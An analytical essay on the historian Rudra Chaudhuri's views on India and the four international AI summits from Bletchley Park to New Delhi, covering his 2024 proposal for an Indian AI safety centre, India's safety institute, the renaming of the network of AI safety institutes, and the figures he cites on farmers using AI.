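# Rudra Chaudhuri on India and the international AI summits

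## Rudra Chaudhuri and the four AI summits

Rudra Chaudhuri is a historian of South Asian diplomacy who directed the think tank Carnegie India from 2018 until the winter of 2025–26. He is now a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a larger think tank in New Delhi. His central claim is that India should judge artificial intelligence by what it does for people, and should use its place in AI diplomacy to get what it needs to deploy the technology. He has made this argument in connection with the AI summits, a series of four intergovernmental meetings. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026.

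The two halves of the claim come from different texts. The first is from an interview Chaudhuri gave to the Indian news agency ANI in December 2025, published in Lokmat Times as *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). He said that Americans and Chinese often talk about superintelligence, while India cares about what AI can do now for "farmers, patients, and students". The second is clearest in his May 2026 essay, *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (2026), where he asks the Indian and American governments to agree on terms under which Indians could use the best American models.

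### From war studies to technology policy

Chaudhuri earned a doctorate in war studies at King's College London and taught there from 2009 to 2022, though he was on leave for the last four years. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Rudra Chaudhuri*, he also set up the British foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy for South Asia at King's and directed it for nine years. His best-known book, *Forged in Crisis*, is a history of relations between India and the United States since 1947. It came out in Britain in 2013 and in the United States and South Asia in 2014.

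An earlier biography, Ashoka University's *Rudra Chaudhuri*, dates from his time at Carnegie India and lists his primary research as diplomatic history and contemporary security. He was then writing a book on the Indian Emergency of 1975–77 and running a project that mapped violent incidents and new infrastructure along India's borders. By the time he left Carnegie India, the Carnegie Endowment's description of his research also included emerging technologies and their role in diplomacy and development.

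His older training shows in how he approaches AI. When he asks in 2026 how India might get advanced American models, he draws on diplomatic precedents such as the India–US nuclear agreement of 2005–2008 and the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a programme of cooperation that the two governments launched in January 2023. He treats a powerful model much like a jet engine, as something one state may or may not let another have. He gives much less attention to whether a given model is safe, or how anyone would find out.

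At Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Chaudhuri's most visible work was the Global Technology Summit, a yearly conference that the centre holds with India's Ministry of External Affairs. The conference is separate from the AI summit series, though the two came to overlap.

Chaudhuri appears to have moved from Carnegie India to ORF just before the New Delhi summit opened, after helping to prepare for it at Carnegie India. The Endowment gave no date for his departure. ANI still called him director of Carnegie India on 11 December 2025. On 3 February 2026 the Endowment named his successor in *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026), with the former ambassador Arun K. Singh taking a leadership role until Mukherjee's arrival in July. Chaudhuri was already an ORF vice president when ANI quoted him at the summit on 18 February,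 in a report that LatestLY ran as *India AI Impact Summit Draws Youth Engagement and Calls for Balanced Regulation*. ORF's staff list still has him in that post, working on technology in diplomacy and statecraft.

### The summits and their vocabulary

Britain called the first meeting to discuss frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Chaudhuri recalls in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024), his only written account of the early summits, that the British government then announced the first AI safety institute. These institutes are state-backed bodies that test AI models or develop the science and standards for testing them. Six months later, in Seoul, a smaller group of governments agreed to build a network of them.

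*For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), by Singh, Bharadwaj and four colleagues at Carnegie India, traces the declarations from one summit to the next. It came out in April 2026, after Chaudhuri had left, and its judgments are theirs, not his. Most of the endorsement figures below come from this study.

| Summit | Dates | Host | Main document | Who endorsed it | India's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
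| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Participant and signatory |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Attended; did not endorse this declaration |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Co-chair |
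| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | India AI Impact Summit Declaration | About 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Host |

Endorsements are only a rough guide to who took part. The Seoul figure covers only the declaration from the leaders' session, and Chaudhuri records India as present at that summit even though the declaration doesn't list it. The counts also vary slightly. Singh and colleagues give nine countries for Seoul but then list ten, which matches Chaudhuri's number, and for Paris they give 57 in the text of an essay and 58 in its table. For New Delhi, they also report attendance by delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government, and about 600,000 people overall.

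India's role grew from one summit to the next. *Paris AI Summit co-chaired by Prime Minister Modi*, from the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, lists the hosts up to Paris, where Narendra Modi and Emmanuel Macron shared the chair. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, from the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, also describes France as host and India as co-chair. In Paris, Modi announced that India would hold the next summit (PMO India, *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, 2025). The press agency PTI gave the New Delhi dates as 16 to 20 February (Rediff, *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026), and the organisers at IndiaAI planned the summit itself for the last two of those days.

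IndiaAI also billed New Delhi as the first global AI summit in the Global South, the usual diplomatic term for developing and middle-income countries, including India. Chaudhuri uses the term freely, though he warns in the 2024 essay that "North" and "South" are broad categories and that countries within each can want different things.

The term "compute" recurs whenever he discusses what such countries need. It means the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run AI models. A country with good programmers and plenty of data still can't train or run models without it, which is why Indian officials bring up the price of compute alongside safety when they talk about AI.

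Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems on which public and private services are built. India's include Aadhaar, the national identity system, and a national payments network. India's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2023 did much to spread the term abroad. Part of the systems' appeal is as a way to regulate. At the Global Technology Summit in December 2023, the lawyer Rahul Matthan discussed his book *The Third Way*, which is about writing rules such as privacy protections into these systems' code so that firms can build on them without breaking the law. Chaudhuri used the phrase "third way" for India's approach in his essay of September 2024.

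Swiss President Guy Parmelin told the New Delhi meeting that Geneva would host the next summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). It will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. India will probably have some say in the summit, since Parmelin called it a key partner for Geneva after talks with Modi, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

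### A small record

Chaudhuri spent these years close to Indian technology diplomacy but has written little about the summits themselves. His 2024 essay, written ten months after Bletchley and four months after Seoul, covers both in a few paragraphs before making a proposal about safety institutes. He calls it "a set of loose thoughts". The 2026 essay mentions the summit series once, for the investment pledges that companies made in New Delhi. Neither essay discusses the Paris summit.

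His remarks to ANI in December 2025 and February 2026 fill part of the gap, but they run to a few sentences each and are mixed with the agency's own phrasing. For example, the headline of the December story uses the phrase "fear-driven regulation", which does not appear in anything ANI quotes him as saying. His own comments on regulation were milder. He said that it is "obviously important", that the government sees India as "pro-innovation", and that some rules will come anyway.

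Chaudhuri has also done a good deal of work with others. He wrote *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (2025), a commentary on AI infrastructure and Indian–American cooperation, with Amlan Mohanty, a technology policy scholar at Carnegie India, and an assessment of iCET with another colleague, Konark Bhandari. He also sat on a panel with Mohanty, Matthan and ORF's president, Samir Saran, from which ORF America, the foundation's sister organisation in the United States, published a set of recommendations. One recommendation is that countries be guaranteed continued access to AI models when geopolitics shifts. This is close to what Chaudhuri argued under his own name in 2026, but the panel had four speakers and there is no record of who proposed what, so the recommendation cannot be attributed to him in particular.

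The same care applies to what his employers publish. Carnegie India takes no institutional positions on policy, and its authors answer for their own views. A reader could miss this because Mohanty and another colleague, Tejas Bharadwaj, published their own essay on the subject, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), on the same website as Chaudhuri's, a month earlier.

### The convener's position

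Chaudhuri was most visible at events, where his own opinions are also hardest to make out. According to the programme of Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023), which opened a month after Bletchley, he began the conference by interviewing India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. Later he chaired a panel on the adoption of digital public infrastructure, with speakers from Microsoft, Amazon, the World Bank and Singapore's monetary authority, and on the last day he talked on stage with the American ambassador. Officials from the British, German and American governments spoke at other sessions, as did the head of global affairs at Anthropic, which builds frontier models.

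Other people moderated the conference's main panels on AI regulation and AI risk, so even a full transcript of Chaudhuri's sessions would be unlikely to show his views on either subject.

The arrangement continued as the Indian summit approached. In April 2025, two months after Paris, Chaudhuri gave the welcome and again interviewed Jaishankar, according to Carnegie India's agenda (2025). That December the centre and the foreign ministry jointly held a smaller conference, Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025), which was an official pre-summit event for New Delhi. At that event, he spoke to ANI about farmers and patients.

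Chaudhuri's testimony is more valuable in one respect because he hears what officials and companies think before they say it publicly, and the 2024 essay is based on such conversations. He writes that people in the negotiations thought access to compute was at least as important as safety, which an outsider would struggle to learn. But he names none of them, so nobody else can check how many there were or how far he agreed with them.

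Convening also has a drawback. A convener needs the minister to come back next year, so he has a reason to express disagreement gently, or to describe official policy without giving his own opinion. Some of Chaudhuri's remarks are of this kind. In December 2025 he told ANI, "I don't think it wants to regulate AI as the innovation curve is developing", referring to the Indian government. This is a forecast of government policy, which he could have made even if he disagreed with that policy. Two months later, in New Delhi, he gave his own view, warning against "over-regulating a sector that we don't understand". Both remarks weigh against regulation, but only the second is evidence of what he believes.

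None of this makes Chaudhuri a government spokesman. In the 2024 essay, he describes at some length Indian industry's fear that a safety institute would become another office it would have to placate, and he designs his proposed institute to avoid that.

Shortly before the New Delhi meeting, Transformer, an AI publication with no such relationships to protect, published *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026). The article credits Bletchley and Seoul with real progress on safety, accuses Macron of "jettisoning the safety focus" in Paris, and expects little from India on the governance of AI. Chaudhuri, talking to ANI from the summit floor, said the event would be "a great success" if it could build a bridge between the technology and ordinary people. He was concerned with whether Indians would take up AI, and a hall full of curious students matters a great deal to that question.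 It has no bearing on Transformer's question of whether governments would bind the companies that build frontier models to any commitments.

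## His 2024 proposal for an Indian AI safety institute

In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, published on 17 September 2024, Chaudhuri treats the Bletchley and Seoul summits mainly as steps towards national safety institutes. No public remark he made during either summit has been found, so his reading is retrospective.

Chaudhuri began with the Bletchley summit, where governments discussed the risks of frontier models and agreed to identify shared risks and build "risk-based policies". He took the Seoul agreement on a network to mean that each signatory would invest in an institute at home and make its work compatible with the others'. Some experts expected the network to set global standards, while others expected only norms that governments might have to consider when revising their own regulations. Chaudhuri thought that either way the network would "at some level, shape and inform future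 global approaches". He noted reports that China was considering an institute too.

India therefore had a reason to take part, since it would otherwise have to accept norms written by other countries. But Chaudhuri never quite argues that India should join the network. He recommends an Indian institute, "globally assimilated, but locally driven", which a country could build without gaining a say in the norms.

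The account is also selective. In *From Safety to Impact*, a later Carnegie India review, Bhatt (2026) credits Bletchley with a scientific reporting mechanism as well as the institutes, and Seoul with voluntary commitments by companies. Chaudhuri mentions neither the reporting mechanism nor the commitments. He was interested in the institutes governments were building and whether India should build one too.

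### Supporters and sceptics in India

As far as Chaudhuri could tell, Indian opinion on an institute was split. Supporters wanted one on India's own terms. They thought other countries in the Global South might copy it, which would keep richer countries from dominating the process. They also thought India could act as a bridge between North and South. Their practical reason was that testing an AI system takes technical skill that the Indian government doesn't necessarily have, and an institute could supply it.

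Sceptics in industry and among policymakers asked what purpose an institute would serve. Several ministries already had their own views on AI regulation, which added to industry's fear of having to deal with another office. Some suspected that India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to.

Chaudhuri says much of this scepticism came from seeing existing institutes as essentially rule-making bodies. This was a mistake, because neither the British nor the American institute could make binding rules. He reports the fear without correcting it, though none of the foreign models he describes is a regulator. He lists a directorate inside the government in Britain, a body focused on standards in the United States, and a centre in a research university in Singapore.

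Others in India were already discussing practical details. In *India's AI Safety Institute*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Ikigai Law describes a roundtable on how to structure and govern such a body, and how to follow global standards while adapting them to Indian uses. The participants seem to have worried less than his sceptics about whose idea it was.

### Compute and the 2023 declaration

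Chaudhuri cites the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), then an alliance of 29 countries, to show that developing countries wanted something besides safety. Its ministers met in New Delhi six weeks after Bletchley and approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which he quotes as recognizing "the need for equitable access to resources". He adds that the negotiators thought compute mattered at least as much as safety, but believed Britain and the United States still cared mainly about safety and risk.

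The quotation is accurate, and the text contains even better evidence for his point. The ministers backed India's plan to use its turn as lead chair in 2024 to promote access to "AI computing", datasets, algorithms and software. But they didn't rank compute against safety. That ranking comes entirely from Chaudhuri's unnamed negotiators. The ministers also committed themselves to "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", listed risks from disinformation to unemployment, and welcomed the Bletchley Declaration as a step forward.

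He also quotes the ministers as calling for "necessary knowledge, skills, infrastructure", but omits the rest of their list, which includes policies, risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms. The full sentence is about managing risk as well as building capacity.

The declaration is weak evidence of what the Global South as a whole wanted. Carnegie India noted in November 2023 that India was one of only four Global South members of GPAI. Indian officials also didn't always put compute first. According to IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI programme, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar spoke at Bletchley about user safety and trust, platform accountability and the use of AI in public services. Compute doesn't appear in its account of his remarks.

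### A centre for builders

Chaudhuri proposes a compromise between the two Indian camps. He would put the centre in a leading technology university, or in an incubator for projects with a social purpose, and connect it to existing communities working on different aspects of AI. It "does not even need to be called an institute". It would have no role in domestic regulation, which he would leave to the ministries and committees already responsible for it.

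The centre would offer laboratories to people working on agriculture, water or health. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans. They would get compute at a fraction of what India was spending on its national AI mission, and could use data from India and countries with similar conditions to adapt open-source language models, which anyone may download and modify. He adds that the Indian government has done this before in health and biotechnology, but he names no example. He also doesn't give a budget or staff size, or say who would run the centre.

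Placing the centre in a university was less original than the essay's subtitle, *The India Way*, suggests. Singapore had already done this with its institute, as Chaudhuri mentions. The centre's intended users were new. It would serve people who wanted to build something with powerful models, whereas the existing institutes worked mainly for governments that wanted to understand them.

Chaudhuri's precedent is India's techno-legal approach to digital public infrastructure, the "third way" of writing rules into code that Matthan's book describes. To protect borrowers' privacy, for example, a government can punish banks that look at records without permission, or it can have engineers build the lending service so that it shares no records until the borrower agrees. Chaudhuri thinks this approach gave India an alternative to American and European regulation, and he sees no reason why India should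 now choose among the British, American and Singaporean models of a safety institute.

This is a fair argument for institutional imagination but a much weaker guide to AI safety. The engineers of a payments system know in advance which rule they want to build in, and they control the code. Even the developers of a frontier model often learn what it can do only by testing it, and in 2024 those developers were mostly American companies. India could build safeguards into the services that use such a model, but not into the model itself.

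### Would the centre do safety work?

The British institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This requires access to the models, preferably with some of their safeguards off, and specialists who know what a dangerous answer looks like. Chaudhuri's list of activities includes none of this. He promises that his centre would meet the safety needs "outlined in the Bletchley Declaration", but every activity he describes is a form of development work. The omission is odd, since he says he drew on conversations with advocates of a "safety first" approach.

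A laboratory for farming applications would still catch some harms. Its staff would notice if a chatbot gave bad advice about pesticides in Marathi, and a British tester probably wouldn't. But governments discussed a different job at Bletchley, and Chaudhuri's proposal, as written, replaces that job with this one.

The best reply in his text is about skills and trust. India lacked people who could test models, and engineers who spend a year adapting open models learn a lot about how those models fail. The centre would have the compute that testers need, and one of the communities connected to it could specialise in safety. Companies might also show more to a body that can't punish them. Chaudhuri wants to keep the centre out of "the shadow of domestic regulations" for the sake of innovation, but distance from regulation could also help testers, since the British institute has likewise relied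 on companies' cooperation.

The reply is more convincing about skills than about priorities. If the centre's backers judge it by its results in agriculture and health, its staff will use their compute there and put off testing for rare catastrophic risks. To prevent this, Chaudhuri would have needed to propose a testing team with its own budget, which he could have done without making the centre a regulator.

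Two Indian practitioners have since put more emphasis on testing. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing firm AiEnsured calls for a regulator that could delay the release of an unsafe frontier model. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary because India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". They disagree about regulation much as Chaudhuri's two camps did. But Padmanabhuni wants foreign models tested for Indian languages, accents, castes and religions even before India builds its own frontier models, and Mangalwedhe thinks independent testing is more urgent than another set of principles.

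### The institute that India announced

Less than six weeks after Chaudhuri's essay appeared, *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) cited reports that the government planned an institute to develop standards, identify risks and give Indian industry tools for evaluating its systems. In December 2024, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model (Rajya Sabha, 2024). There is no evidence that Chaudhuri's essay influenced the plan.

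On 8 January 2025 IndiaAI signed an agreement with Microsoft that included support for establishing the institute, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI and Microsoft join hands to harness Artificial Intelligence's potential* (2025). Microsoft is an awkward partner because it sells AI services that the institute might have to test. The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute at the end of January, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

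The design resembles Chaudhuri's in some respects. It has a hub and spokes, much like his physical centre with connections to outside communities. Between May and July 2025, IndiaAI asked universities, research bodies, companies and start-ups to apply as partners. Each partner would set up a "cell" to do the technical work the institute assigned. The mandate covers research, guidelines, training and preparation for more advanced AI, but includes no power to punish. IndiaAI also wants approaches to safety that are "relevant to the developing world".

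In other respects the government's plan differed from Chaudhuri's. It kept the word "safety" and asked for tools, benchmarks and measurement systems to reduce AI risks, whereas he had asked for laboratories for farming and health. Applicants had to be Indian institutions or legal entities under Indian law, so the technologists from Kenya and Nauru in his proposal have no obvious way to take part. On the same occasion, Vaishnaw announced more than 18,000 graphics processors, the chips that supply most AI compute. Chaudhuri had wanted compute and safety work combined, but IndiaAI runs the processor scheme separately from its safety work.

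IndiaAI had 13 projects under way in its safe and trusted AI programme by October 2026. Some predate the institute, since the government told parliament in December 2024 that it had already selected projects on explaining AI decisions, testing AI governance and auditing algorithms. Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five more in October 2025. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting edge solutions* describes work on detecting faked voices, video and signatures, and a study of gender bias in language models for agriculture. A fourth project, Anvil, will test language models for security weaknesses and is the closest to the British institute's work.

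These are useful projects about harms that Indians already face. They are closer to safety work than anything in Chaudhuri's essay, but none is described as testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

It isn't clear that the institute fully exists. IndiaAI treated it as established in its call for partners, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March 2026 as already at work. But in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), published that October, IndiaAI's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said more projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution". An opinion article published a week earlier, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), called for India to get one. Most likely, India has a programme of safety grants under the institute's name but hasn't finished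 setting up the institute.

The institute has so far delivered little of its mandate. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, are among the first things IndiaAI asked it to develop. But Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, told Business Standard that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark".

The government has extended the techno-legal approach from digital infrastructure to AI. In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised to publish, within a month, a consultation paper that would lay the basis for a techno-legal regulatory framework (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). The paper was late by 6 December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The ministry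 is handling regulation itself, as Chaudhuri recommended. But its explanation for the delay illustrates the weakness in his analogy, because officials can't easily write rules into technical systems while the most capable models keep changing.

### What became of the network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two months after Chaudhuri's essay. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. India was not among them, but Kenya was, so the network had an African member before India could offer itself as a bridge to the Global South.

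The leading institutes soon dropped "safety" from their names, whereas Chaudhuri had suggested that India could do without the word "institute". In February 2025 the British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. That June the American government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The trade publication MLex reported the change in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*.

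The network continued under its new name. In 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance from a model, and keeping proper records. It builds on a publication from NIST, the American standards agency. The network's members are the same as in 2024 and still don't include India.

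Chaudhuri's forecast has held, though the qualifier "at some level" made it hard to get wrong. The experts who expected norms at most have so far been more accurate than those who expected global standards. The guidance covers how to test a model, but no government has to require the tests or keep a model that fails them off the market. It may still matter to India, because Indian evaluators who want foreign companies to accept their results will probably have to follow methods India had no part in writing.

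By late 2026, however, Indian officials were more worried about talks between the United States and China than about the network. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington that September to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Two weeks later, Shrivastava objected that any consultation leading to regulations must include India and other countries. The supporters of an institute whom Chaudhuri described had made much the same complaint in 2024, when they feared that a group of mostly rich countries would settle the norms. Now the United States and China might settle them alone, and an institute of the kind Chaudhuri proposed would give India little influence over either country.

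## From safety to action and impact: Paris and the road to New Delhi

The subject of the summits changed twice after Seoul. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public uses of AI. A year later, India chose the word "impact" for its summit and assigned safety to one of seven working groups. Chaudhuri has no known published comment on Paris, but in December 2025 he gave ANI a short account of India's approach that closely fits the new direction.

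### What changed in Paris

The governments at Bletchley warned of AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", as Trisha Ray recalls in an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who was president of the Carnegie Endowment until 2026, attended all four summits. In Singh and Cuéllar's *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026), a podcast interview, he remembers Bletchley as a small gathering where people were hopeful about science but worried that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

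The signatories in Paris had a longer list of concerns, and safety was now only part of one of them. Their statement set out six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and closer international cooperation.

Cuéllar thinks the change was predictable. Europe's data protection laws had given its governments a reputation mainly as regulators, and the French, who had a promising AI company in Mistral, wanted to be seen nearer the frontier. He doesn't regard this as a retreat from safety, and cites ROOST, a project announced in Paris to build open-source safety tools for companies that can't afford their own.

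The United States and Britain refused to sign. The Americans put innovation first and warned that regulation would slow it, according to Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025), the agenda for that April's conference. Vice-President J.D. Vance had told the Paris meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. *India's Way Ahead on AI*, published by India's World, contrasts that remark with his enthusiasm for building infrastructure. The British government objected for nearly the opposite reason, saying the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

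China signed, and so did India as co-chair. As the next host, India therefore inherited a series that both its founder, Britain, and the leading AI power, the United States, had declined to endorse. "Impact" was an easier word for Washington to accept than "safety", whether or not Indian officials chose it for that reason.

Indians also had a new reason to think they could build models themselves. Shortly before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on standard tests, using fewer and less advanced chips and at what it said was a fraction of the cost. Its success made a sovereign model, one a country develops at home to depend less on foreign suppliers, look affordable. Modi told the Paris summit that India was building a large language model suited to its own diversity. That April, Carnegie India held a panel on DeepSeek's success.

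### India's agenda

The Indian government organised the New Delhi summit around three themes, or "sutras": people, planet and progress. Carnegie India describes the summit as centred on AI's real-world impact, in sharp contrast to Bletchley's discussion of existential risk. Seven working groups, which the government called "chakras", prepared the details on human capital, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

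In a speech in September 2025, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, said AI was "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to become rich "before they grow old". A government that believes this will worry more about missing out on AI than about moving too fast. Accordingly, the summit's main competition, the Global Impact Challenge, rewarded uses of AI in areas such as health, farming and climate.

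Ray found much of this attractive but objected to treating safety as a separate theme, since the other six depend on it. Her example is an advice service for small farmers. A system trained to be right on average may be badly wrong in an unusual season, and a farmer who trusts a confident but mistaken forecast can lose a crop. On this view, a country can't achieve impact first and add safety later. Ray also noticed that India's own safety institute was missing from the agenda.

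Safety did have a place in the preparations. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025) describes an official pre-summit meeting with Oxford researchers that Carnegie India and ORF helped to organise. The guests included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, staff of the British institute and executives from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants discussed the balance between innovation and accountability, and caste-based bias, which they thought governance debates often overlooked. Chaudhuri attended, but the organisers' account doesn't include anything he said.

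### Chaudhuri between the summits

Chaudhuri had an obvious chance to discuss Paris at the April conference. Besides interviewing the foreign minister, he talked on stage with Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology official, about Indian–American cooperation. He also chaired a panel on TRUST, which the two governments had just announced as a framework for working together on AI, semiconductors, medicines and nuclear power. He wasn't on the separate panel about India's coming AI summit, which included Krishnan and Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs.

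Chaudhuri may have mentioned Paris in one of his own sessions, but no essay, newspaper column or interview of his about the summit has been found. His later enthusiasm for practical uses of AI doesn't show what he thought of it, because someone with those views could have welcomed what the French did or thought they had talked too much about European companies.

Chaudhuri stated his position before the New Delhi summit most clearly in an ANI interview of 11 December 2025, which the Indian newspaper The Tribune carried. He contrasted American and Chinese talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with India's interest in present uses. As an example, he said that 16 million Indian farmers were getting AI-driven guidance on crop decisions in 19 or 20 languages.

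The contrast is a little too simple, since Vance had gone to Paris to promote infrastructure and Chaudhuri's own think tank had just helped run an AI safety meeting in New Delhi. But it is a fair description of emphasis, and Chaudhuri has kept to it. A year later he told ANI that the Americans and Chinese were concentrating on the best models while India would be where people used them at scale, according to Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026).

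Chaudhuri's comments on regulation mainly described the government's pro-innovation stance. He did not demand in this interview that regulation favour innovation.

More than ten semiconductor projects were under way in India, in manufacturing, assembly and testing, and Chaudhuri thought they showed that the early sceptics were wrong. He was more cautious about American export controls. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" had sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips, and India was unhappy with its place. President Trump's administration had scrapped the rule and was considering another. Chaudhuri pointed to new investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google and, in ANI's paraphrase, argued that India, as a future hub for data centres, needed a "pragmatic" system.

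### Sixteen million farmers

The farming example is important to his argument because it is his only evidence in the interview that AI already benefits ordinary Indians on a large scale. He did not name the service or give a source. Two publications from the government's Press Information Bureau describe the most likely candidates: *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), issued just before the New Delhi summit, and *The Kisan Sarathi Platform* (2026), issued that June.

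| Service | Reach | Languages | What farmers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri's example, December 2025 | 16 million farmers | 19–20 | Guidance on crop decisions |
| Monsoon forecasts, 2025 | 38.8 million farmers in 13 states | 5 | Text messages about when the rains will start locally |
| Kisan e-Mitra, to December 2025 | 9.3 million queries | 11 | A chatbot on government schemes, including crop insurance |
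| Kisan Sarathi, June 2026 | 29.5 million registered farmers | 13 | Advice on crops, prices and weather, with access to human experts |

None of these matches his figure. He may have been thinking of a state or private programme, or have added several together. The number of farmers is plausible, since the forecasts alone reached more than twice as many. The number of languages is harder to explain, because no official service in the table works in more than 13.

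Large registration totals can also overstate use. By June 2026, Kisan Sarathi had 29.5 million registered farmers but had handled only about 1.9 million queries, or roughly one for every fifteen farmers, so many of them may never have asked a question. Nearly all had registered by visiting a local farm science centre, and only about 21,500 had used the mobile app.

The monsoon forecasts are better evidence for Chaudhuri's argument than the example he chose. The project combined AI weather models with 125 years of Indian rainfall records and sent farmers the forecasts before they sowed. In follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their plans, mostly by adjusting when they prepared the land and sowed, or which crops and inputs they used. The forecasts also gave probabilities, which partly addresses Ray's worry about false confidence.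 The bureau reports no results for harvests or incomes, but the surveys show that farmers acted on the AI forecasts, which a count of registrations can't show.

### What India should ask for

Other Indian analysts published advice for the host. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the New Delhi defence think tank IDSA, includes recommendations on India's policy stance and on keeping the debate "results-oriented". Chaudhuri published no comparable list, so his aims for the summit have to be inferred from scattered remarks.

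In 2024 Chaudhuri wanted cheap compute for people building useful things in developing countries, with India providing the laboratories. By December 2025 he wanted American export rules that would let India's data centres buy the chips they needed. A summit could help with the first request by getting governments and companies to pool resources. It could do little about the second, because the United States sets its own export rules and would negotiate them with India directly.

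ORF America's *The Need for New Deals*, on the closed-door roundtable in California where Chaudhuri spoke on 16 December, gives much more specific advice than his short list. That advice can't be assumed to be his. Participants wanted India to choose a few priorities and build on its digital public infrastructure. They worried that open-source models were falling further behind proprietary ones, which could leave poorer countries building on weaker technology. Some wanted ways to charge for data, while others feared that strict controls would cut countries off from the benefits of AI.

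These are the participants' conclusions, and at least one is in tension with Chaudhuri's own remarks. The roundtable favoured data centres over semiconductor manufacturing in the near term, whereas five days earlier he had praised India's semiconductor projects to ANI. He could consistently hold both views, but nobody could have inferred his praise for those projects from the roundtable's conclusion.

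### Modi's speech and Chaudhuri's interview

Much of what Chaudhuri told ANI was already in Modi's opening address in Paris, which PMO India published in full. Modi said that AI could transform lives through "health, education, agriculture and so much more", the same three sectors as Chaudhuri's examples of patients, students and farmers. Modi also said that governance meant promoting innovation as well as managing risks, and that it had to give the Global South access to compute, talent, data and money. He spent two sentences near the end on superintelligence, saying that some people worried about it but that only humans held the key to their future.

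Chaudhuri did not necessarily get any of this from Modi. His essay on compute and safety institutes came out five months before the speech, and it drew on a position Indian negotiators had held since 2023. By the time of the interview, that position was common in Indian AI diplomacy.

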